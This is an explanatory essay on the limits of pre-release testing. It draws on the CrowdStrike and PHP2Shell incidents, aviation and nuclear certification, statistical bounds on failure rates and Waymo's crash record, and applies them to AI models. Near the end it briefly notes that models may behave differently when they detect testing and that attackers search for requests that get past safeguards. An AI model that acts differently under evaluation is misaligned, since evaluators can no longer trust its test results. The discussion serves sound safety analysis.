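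CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Many computers crashed every time they restarted, so they couldn't download the corrected file and staff had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike had tested new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent files like this one to all customers at once. If it had sent the file to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files. But customers in the later stages now wait longer for protection, so the right length for each stage depends on whether a faulty update or an attack during the wait is more likely to harm them.

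### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP. In 2024, during its first outside security audit in several years, its developers saw signs that it could mishandle its own data when it ran out of memory. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that they knew of no way to exploit the fault. Each possible fix risked breaking other programs or creating new problems, and the security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on one. Adams would have advised most customers to leave this kind of fault alone.

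On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif, working with AI, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run programs on someone else's server. OpenAI and other companies also found the flaw, along with a related one. The security team made fixing both its top priority and planned to publish the fixes on 22 October.

Details of the two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, leaked two days before the planned release of the fix. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the timeline. The flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 on 20 October, and PHP moved the release forward by a day. About five hours later, Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack. At 03:59 the next morning Fastly, which filters traffic for websites, recorded the first scan by a tool named after the flaws. At 07:41 a distributor published software containing the fix, so attackers could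 study it for more than six hours before the official release at 14:00.

Many people feared that attackers with AI would break into websites faster than administrators could update them. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test in which a security company gave five AI models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three models, which anyone can download, failed, one after more than 20 hours. The fear was therefore reasonable, but the makers of the two models that succeeded restrict and monitor their use.

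The mass break-in didn't happen. About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed successes. Some were still serious: Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government.

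In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins can't settle this, because the attack was difficult to adapt to each site but many organisations also updated quickly or took their sites offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* adds that attackers could have copied passwords from a server's memory and might use them months later, even after the fix is installed.

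The weakest part of the repair was the last step, installing the fix. Cybernews cites an estimate that more than half of the 50 million-plus exposed servers still lacked it on 19 November. PHP released 18 more security fixes that day, seven of them for critical flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026), nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported. The foundation behind PHP had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Companies saved a great deal of money by building on free software, but few paid to maintain it.

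### Duties before and after sale

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers digital products from baby monitors to computer programs. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now* (2026) sets out manufacturers' main duties. Before sale, they must assess the security risks, design the product to reduce them and show that it meets the Act's requirements. Most can certify their own products, but some products that matter more for security need an outside assessor. After sale, manufacturers must deal with flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

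These main duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) explains that the rules for bodies that assess products took effect on 11 June 2026, and the duty to report attacks on 11 September. The reporting duty already covers products on the market, but the other duties will cover products sold before the 2027 date only if the manufacturer substantially changes them.

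Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours, as Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that governments would hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which could leak or be used by their own intelligence agencies. The Act lets manufacturers withhold some details from the EU's cybersecurity agency in exceptional cases, but the national response team still receives the report.

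The Act requires a product to have no *known exploitable* flaws when it goes on sale, so a fault like the one PHP's developers noticed in 2024 might not count until somebody worked out how to attack it. PHP is free, and the Act exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from. But the manufacturer of a firewall that contains PHP is responsible for the whole product, including the free parts.

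Software that people reach only through a browser isn't a covered product on its own, so an AI model that a company offers only on a website would fall outside the Act. If the company also supplies an app that can't work without the model, the processing on the company's servers may count as part of the app.

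## How do airliners reach failure rates that no test can show?

A new airliner must satisfy a regulator before it carries passengers, and because flying is now so safe, people often cite aviation as proof that experts can establish safety in advance. The sociologist John Downer, in *Book Review*, notes that there were 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, and that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. Downer has written several studies of how regulators could know that a new airliner will be as reliable as today's are. He concludes that they could not know this from tests and calculations alone, and that much of the evidence comes from earlier aircraft.

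### Type certification and the one-in-a-billion target

*Type certification* is a regulator's approval of a new aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it after the manufacturer has used calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design meets detailed rules for the structure, engines and other systems.

The strictest requirement concerns failures that would destroy the aircraft. As the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) explains, engineers must show that the chance of losing the aircraft through any failure, or combination of failures, is one in a billion or less. The figure is per hour of flight. Regulators reached it by working back from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of those.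 Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, a kind of failure that just meets the target would happen about once every 20 years across the whole fleet, or once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test a system for anywhere near that many hours before selling it.

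### Multiplying small numbers

Manufacturers argue for the figure by calculation. They test parts to find out how often each one fails, add backups, and multiply the probabilities. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives an example. If a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, and its backup has the same chance, the chance that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

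or one in 100 million. A laboratory can measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 much more easily than one in 100 million, so backups let engineers claim a reliability far beyond anything they have observed.

The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. Suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both parts at once. The chance of losing both is then about

0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.0001² ≈ 0.000001

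or one in a million, which is a hundred times worse. Nearly all the risk now comes from the shared causes, so the engineers need to know how common those are. They could test the two parts together and count the joint failures, but these are so rare that the test would take far too long.

Shared causes have defeated backups many times. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and all four engines stopped. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft glided out of the cloud. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the controls. Mechanics once left the same oil seals off all three engines of a Lockheed airliner. When the Ariane 5 rocket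 first flew in 1996, its guidance computer shut down because of a number too large for it to handle, and so did the backup, which ran the same software.

Engineers can make joint failures rarer by giving the backup a different design. Downer cites experiments in which different designs failed together less often than identical parts, but more often than they would have if their failures had been fully independent. Designers with similar training tend to make similar assumptions, and both designs usually have to work in the same weather.

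Extra parts can also cause accidents. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%. With four, it rises to 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion is greater than the reduction in the risk of losing all the engines. Boeing has made a similar argument, with much smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 only two engines.

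### What a test leaves out

The figures for individual parts come from tests, and a test differs from real service in more ways than anyone can list, so testers have to decide which differences matter. Philosophers call this difficulty the *problem of relevance* (Downer, 2019, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*). A test may omit something important that nobody thought of, and a further test to check for this could have the same weakness.

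Experts can disagree about whether even a simple test reflects real flight conditions. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, testers fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, reports that critics wanted 250 knots, the maximum speed allowed at low altitude. The FAA replied that a higher speed might make the test easier, because the stress on a fan blade depends on how much of the bird it slices off and at what angle. The pilots' association doubted that anyone had proved this.

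*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) takes Aloha Airlines Flight 243 as its main case. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's intended life, and no major cracks appeared. In April 1988, Flight 243, a 19-year-old 737, was flying between Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot length of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

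Boeing's test section was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft had flown for years in warm, salty air, and poor bonding had let water between its metal sheets. The metal corroded, and tiny cracks around a row of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack. Boeing had also designed the fuselage so that a tear would stop at reinforcing straps and open a small flap. It tested this by driving blades through a pressurised section, because it expected broken engine blades to cause the largest tears.

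American investigators also criticised Aloha's maintenance, so better inspections might have prevented the accident. Downer accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether it was avoidable. Either way, the 150,000 successful cycles were poor evidence about an old, corroded aircraft.

### Learning from the last aircraft

Airliners fail about as rarely as the calculations predict, which is surprising if tests omit important conditions and backups fail together. Under those circumstances, the calculations shouldn't be able to predict such low failure rates, and engineers should have trouble achieving them. But among 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators identified, only 12.5% resulted from the aircraft's design or systems. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024), a book on technologies that must not fail, tries to explain how the industry achieved this reliability.

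Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that engineers made airliners this reliable by learning from failures. Each tenfold improvement in reliability requires them to understand rarer events, and they can learn only part of what they need from tests and models. To learn the rest, they need many aircraft in service and thorough investigations when something goes wrong.

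Much of this learning comes from minor problems. The National Academies' *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* describes how airlines report mechanical problems to the manufacturer, including ones that only delay a flight. The manufacturer changes the design and tells airlines how to modify their existing aircraft. If the problem affects safety, the FAA can make the change compulsory by issuing an *airworthiness directive*. After the Aloha accident, engineers revised their inspection methods and their theory of how cracks join up.

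The lessons remain useful only if the next aircraft resembles the last one. Downer therefore thinks design stability is essential. Manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with lighter composites because their decades of knowledge about how aluminium bends, cracks and corrodes would no longer have applied. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a "fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

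The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, had no such history. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in flight near Italy. Comets returned to service before investigators had found the cause, and another broke up in April. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal at the corners of squarish openings in the fuselage, where stress concentrated. Later airliners had rounded windows. The two aircraft had made about 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland had put a test section through more than 16,000 pressure cycles, but its engineers had earlier pressurised the same section far beyond normal levels, which inadvertently made the metal more resistant to fatigue.

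### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, was much less like other aircraft, and airlines operated only 14. No passenger died in one for 24 years, so Concorde could appear at the top of lists of the safest airliners. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* recounts how, in July 2000, a strip of titanium on a Paris runway set off a series of failures in an Air France Concorde, and 113 people died. That crash gave Concorde one of the worst records of any airliner, with one fatal crash in roughly 80,000 flights, or 12.5 per million.

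Neither ranking meant much, because with only one crash, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3 to 70 per million flights. A popular conventional airliner makes 80,000 flights within weeks, so engineers soon learn much more about it. Engineers did have some warning before the Concorde crash. Burst tyres had punctured the aircraft's fuel tanks before, notably at Washington in 1979, and the manufacturers had made some changes in response. But a small fleet gives engineers fewer such warnings, and less evidence that a remedy is good enough.

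### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers claim failure rates as low as those for aircraft, with far less experience to support them. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, examine the AP1000, an American reactor. Its maker, Westinghouse, calculated that the core would melt about once in 2.4 million years of operation. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were AP1000s, they would take about 5,500 years to accumulate that much experience. But the reactors have many different designs, so what engineers learn from one may not apply to another.

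The AP1000 nuclear reactor also has an emergency cooling system that can work for about three days without outside electricity. Water flows by gravity from a tank in the roof onto the steel vessel around the reactor, and rising air carries away the heat. At Fukushima in Japan, a tsunami in 2011 flooded the generators that powered the emergency cooling, and three reactors melted down. The AP1000's system doesn't depend on such generators, but operators know much less about how it might fail than about how pumps fail.

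Engineers calculate the overall risk with *probabilistic safety assessment*. They list events that could start an accident, trace which safety systems would then have to fail, and combine the probabilities. American regulators made the method prominent with a 1975 study known as WASH-1400. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) describes the objections. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had worked on earlier studies, rejected the new approach, arguing that it would be "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data. In 1978 a review group appointed by the regulator found that the new studies did not emphasize their uncertainties enough. The regulator stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but the method itself spread around the world.

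*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares such predictions with what happened. At the pessimistic end, assessments for the most common kind of reactor predicted one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation and one large release of radioactivity in 100,000. The world's reactors had run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 years, so those rates implied about one damaged core and 0.1 large releases. Sornette and colleagues count three to five damaged cores and two to four large releases, depending on whether Fukushima is treated as one accident or three.

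They warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers. If the predictions were right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more damaged cores would still be 8% to 19%. The chance of two or more large releases would be much lower, at about 1% or less. But one of the two that occurred was at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a different kind from those in the assessments. Without Chernobyl, Fukushima is the only large release, and the chance of at least one such release is 10% to 14%.

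The methods are a stronger reason for doubt than the count. Sornette and colleagues explain that assessments generally treated each reactor separately and largely ignored its surroundings, so they missed the possibility that one earthquake or flood could disable several reactors and block the roads help would use. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all studies comparing assessments with experience have found that the assessments greatly underestimate the risk.

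Downer and Ramana add that engineers use the same knowledge to design a reactor and to predict how it will fail, so a mistake in that knowledge can make the reactor less safe and the prediction wrong. That is often true, but engineers can also leave generous safety margins for things they don't understand. When part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, although nobody had predicted that particular accident.

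### The 737 MAX

The 737 had been in service for almost 50 years when the FAA approved the MAX version in 2017. Boeing certified it as a change to the existing design, so the unchanged parts didn't have to meet all the latest rules. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

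During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times stronger and let it act on just one sensor's reading. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken activation and correct it within seconds, so they rated such a failure as less than catastrophic. Under that rating, neither the one-in-a-billion target nor the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applied. In October 2018 a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard.

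The FAA had let Boeing's own employees approve much of the work on MCAS. American regulators have delegated work to manufacturers' employees since the 1920s, partly to save money and partly because those employees know the aircraft best. Downer reports that the company engineers doing this work outnumbered the FAA's certification staff by about three to one in 1980 and eleven to one in 1992. An internal review in 1989 found that the FAA had delegated the most work on advanced computer systems, where designs were newest, and the least on familiar subjects such as aircraft structures.

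Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the changes as small. Airlines wanted to avoid sending experienced 737 pilots to a simulator for the MAX, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS. Regulators can examine new designs more closely than light modifications, but Downer doubts that any rule could define exactly what a light modification is. The older 737s' record provided good evidence about the wings and much of the fuselage but little about MCAS.

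The industry's method of learning from accidents also worked too slowly. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency told pilots how to respond to it and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and in 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

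### How much do tests and models contribute?

Many engineers would say that Downer expects too much of tests. Downer and Ramana quote Edward Constant, a historian of technology, who replied to similar criticism that "most of our stuff more or less works most of the time". Engineers can use an incomplete theory to show that a wing is strong enough. The National Academies describe how manufacturers test samples of a new material from many batches for strength, fatigue, corrosion and crack growth. This testing almost certainly catches many problems that would otherwise appear in service.

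Risk calculations can be useful even when the total is wrong, because they help engineers find the weakest part of a design. *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear regulation, argues that better risk assessment gradually made reactors both safer and more efficient, according to *Book Review*, a LessWrong post. The reviewer isn't sure the assessments deserve that much credit. Sornette and colleagues also consider them valuable for improving a plant, and they found that nuclear incidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl. Many other safety measures changed in the same period, so it's unclear how much the calculations contributed to that drop.

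Downer agrees that tests and analysis are vital. He and the engineers disagree about how much of the last few tenfold improvements in reliability came from them and how much came from experience in service. The best way to find out would be to compare predicted failure rates with actual ones, for both familiar and new parts. If most of the improvement came from tests and analysis, new parts should meet their predictions about as often as familiar ones. If more of it came from experience, as Downer argues, new parts should miss their predictions more often, and by more, until engineers have learned from using them.

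Boeing's 787, which entered service in 2011, gives some evidence for each side. Boeing estimated that one of its new lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. That implied about a 0.5% chance of even one such event in the fleet's first 52,000 hours, but there were two. The composite fuselage was a much larger change, and no crash has been traced to it. But manufacturers had already used composites for decades in smaller parts and then in tail sections, so Boeing could rely on service experience as well as tests. Two examples can't settle the question, and neither can the accident rate alone, because pilot training, air traffic control and weather forecasting improved along with the aircraft.

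The evidence so far favours Downer's account of the very lowest failure rates. Type certification gives the most assurance when a new airliner closely resembles designs already proven in service and the tests concentrate on what has changed. These conditions are hard to meet for products that change as quickly as AI models do. Even in aviation, the regulator needs enough expertise of its own to notice when a manufacturer describes a large change as a small one.

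## How much can testing before release prove?

Downer's main objection to aircraft tests is that they leave out conditions that later turn out to matter. But even if a test reproduced real service perfectly, a rare failure might not occur during it. Statisticians can calculate how much testing without a failure proves, and it proves very little about whether failures are as rare as aviation regulators require. Developers can test an AI model much faster than an aircraft or a car, so they can rule out rarer failures, but only if the tests resemble what users will do.

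### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a product works correctly with probability R each time someone uses it. If the uses are independent, the chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is Rⁿ. A tester who wants to be 95% confident looks for the value of R at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening. More generally, for a confidence level C,

Rⁿ = 1 − C

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

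n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When the failure rate F = 1 − R is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So if n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The same calculation gives the rule that a trial of 3n patients will probably reveal a side effect that affects one in n.

Here 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty testers would see no failures in n tests. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what people knew about the product beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

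Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations with an AI model and finds no dangerous answers. The developer can claim a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000. If people have a billion conversations a day with the model, that rate would allow up to 300,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number might be zero, but the developer can't tell from 10,000 tests.

A single failure in the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A developer can't restore the 3/n limit by fixing the fault and dropping the failure from the count, because a corrected model, like any corrected program, must be treated as new. Rerunning the same 10,000 conversations also gives weak evidence if the developer used them to guide the correction.

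### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set a target for flight software of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. One copy would need more than a million years to accumulate that many hours, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years.

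That is only the average wait for one failure. To claim with 95% confidence that the system meets the target, the manufacturer would have to run the 10,000 copies for about 340 years without a failure. Test equipment for such systems is so expensive that manufacturers can rarely run more than ten copies.

Programmers normally fix faults as they find them, so the program improves during testing. *Reliability growth models* use past failures to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% early on to 0.08% after the sixth fix. A curve fitted to the figures implied that each further fix would divide the failure rate by about four.

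If the program handles ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight involves 360,000 of them, and the target allows fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. According to the curve, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

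The method would take far too long even if the curve were exactly right. The curve may also be wrong, and engineers can check its predictions only while failures are still common enough to count.

Adding backups doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, any two particular versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose the programmers made similar mistakes, so two of the three versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of never seeing such a failure. They might then treat the versions as independent and claim that the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was.

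John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments work only on fairly unreliable software, which fails often enough to produce data. Experiments therefore can't show that versions fail independently when the software almost never fails.

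### What other evidence adds

Besides running tests, engineers may have inspected the design or used a similar program for years. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with the test results. They start with a probability based on what they already know, then revise it as the results come in.

Littlewood and a colleague, Lorenzo Strigini, examined this approach in 1993. They showed that if engineers start with no particular view about the failure rate, and a program then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is about

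t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. Engineers could be confident of less than one failure in a billion hours only if they were nearly that confident before testing started. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good programming methods or experience with earlier products could justify such confidence.

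Other evidence can still make a modest test much more useful. Suppose an inspection has left engineers 90% sure that a program doesn't contain a certain fault, which would cause 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If the fault were there, 10,000 tests would come out clean only 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the fault is present is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.006

so the engineers' doubt has dropped from 10% to 0.6%. But if the fault would cause only one failure in 100,000 uses, the same clean tests reduce their doubt from 10% to just 9%. For very rare faults, nearly all the confidence has to come from the inspection, and the tests can't reveal whether the inspectors were right to be 90% sure.

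### Self-driving cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. American crashes had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The zero-failure formula gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to match that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

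Since some deaths are likely over such a distance, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate. Estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the hundred cars. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers couldn't establish the death rate by test-driving before release.

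Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers need far fewer miles to study them. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would normally be enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. The robotaxi company Waymo has now passed that figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

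Waymo's own analysis, which counted its crashes regardless of fault, found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, and crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common. But Waymo had only about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

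The comparison depends on some judgements about the figures for human drivers. Waymo has to report its crashes to federal regulators, but people don't report all of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore raised the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that injury crashes were 81% less common than with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, Waymo's rate for all crashes was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo's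 advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

Other drivers caused most of 78 recent Waymo crashes involving an injury or an air bag deployment, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which draws on Waymo's crash reports. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's vehicles mostly erred by being too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place.

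The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by the end of June 2026, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and a motorcyclist in Arizona later that year. A pedestrian died in a third crash, in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

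At the national average, 271 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths. With two deaths, the 95% limit on Waymo's rate is

6.3 / 271 million ≈ 2.3 per 100 million miles

or about twice the national average. So the record can't yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Counting only deaths that Waymo caused would bring its total to zero, but a fair comparison would then have to leave out blameless human drivers too. The national average is also only a rough guide, because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

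If Waymo's cars really reduce deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles of driving would give a good chance of showing it. Waymo could reach that distance in less than two years at its recent pace. It added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Until then, the large fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths.

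Waymo drove all of these miles while running a taxi service, so it couldn't have had this record before the service opened. Kalra and Paddock had assumed a fleet of 100 test cars, but Waymo has more than 4,000 because passengers pay to ride in them. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to judge whether new software is ready, and later checks that judgement against the crash record.

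### What Waymo's miles left out

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that on 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

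AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo's cars had eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which involved a collision. The 82% reduction in Waymo's comparison was not evidence about freeways, because the human figures exclude them. The comparison also counted injuries, and these incidents caused none. A car that drives into a construction area endangers the workers there, but an injury count won't show that danger until the car hits someone.

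Waymo had already tried to fix the problem after similar incidents in May. It paused freeway rides, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. California's regulators said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its cars and software also make the overall record harder to interpret, since the current cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Strictly speaking, Kalra and Paddock's figures apply only to a car that stays the same throughout. An update probably leaves most of a car's abilities intact, so the old miles are still useful evidence, but nobody can calculate exactly how useful.

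### Testing AI models

A test car can't drive 275 million miles overnight, but a developer can speed up testing by running many copies of an AI model at once. Butler and Finelli recognized that faster testing could make a great difference. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they need 16 days to reach the target that takes over a million years for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli dismissed this example because flight computers don't work that way.

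Language models come closer to it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each finishes a test conversation in ten seconds. That makes 100 tests a second:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Time needed | Failures this rate would cause in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 minutes | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 hours | 1,000 |
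| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 11 months | 1 |

So a developer could rule out quite rare failures before release if the test conversations were a fair sample of real ones. Agents take longer to test. If each test took an agent a full day, the 1,000 copies would need more than eight years to complete three million tests.

Someone also has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take longer than running the test. People can't read three million conversations, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. If the judge detects only half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it never detects a particular kind of dangerous answer, the tests prove nothing about that kind.

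A bigger problem is that real conversations may differ from the test conversations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100 very long conversations and never in shorter ones. If only one test conversation in 10,000 is very long, 10,000 tests will almost certainly find no dangerous answers. If one real conversation in 20 is very long, the model will give 500,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations, well above the upper limit of 300,000 that the formula seemed to give. This is the problem of relevance again, and running more tests of the same kind would do little to solve it.

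*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request, such as its formatting, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

Attackers make the average failure rate less useful, as they do for other software. If one request in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, three million random tests have about a 74% chance of finding no such request, but an attacker can search for one deliberately. Hired testers, like those who attacked GPT-4, can search too, but a more skilled or patient attacker might find a request they missed.

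Developers also replace their models often, sometimes within months. They can run three million tests on each new version overnight, but a record of real use is harder to replace. Waymo has built its record over several years, and much of a record like that may not apply to a new model.

### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to base approval on measured failure rates. They argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but don't specify an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. Their paper, *Bounding the Black Box*, proposes a two-stage certificate.

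First, a regulator publicly sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs it applies to, ε. For a car's camera, the range might include a certain amount of glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The developer must then show that the system fails no more often than δ within that range. Outside examiners can repeat the check without seeing inside the model.

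The developer uses a statistical method called RoMA, which starts with an input the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can use the curve to estimate how often the system would give a wrong answer, even if it gave none in the sample. A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

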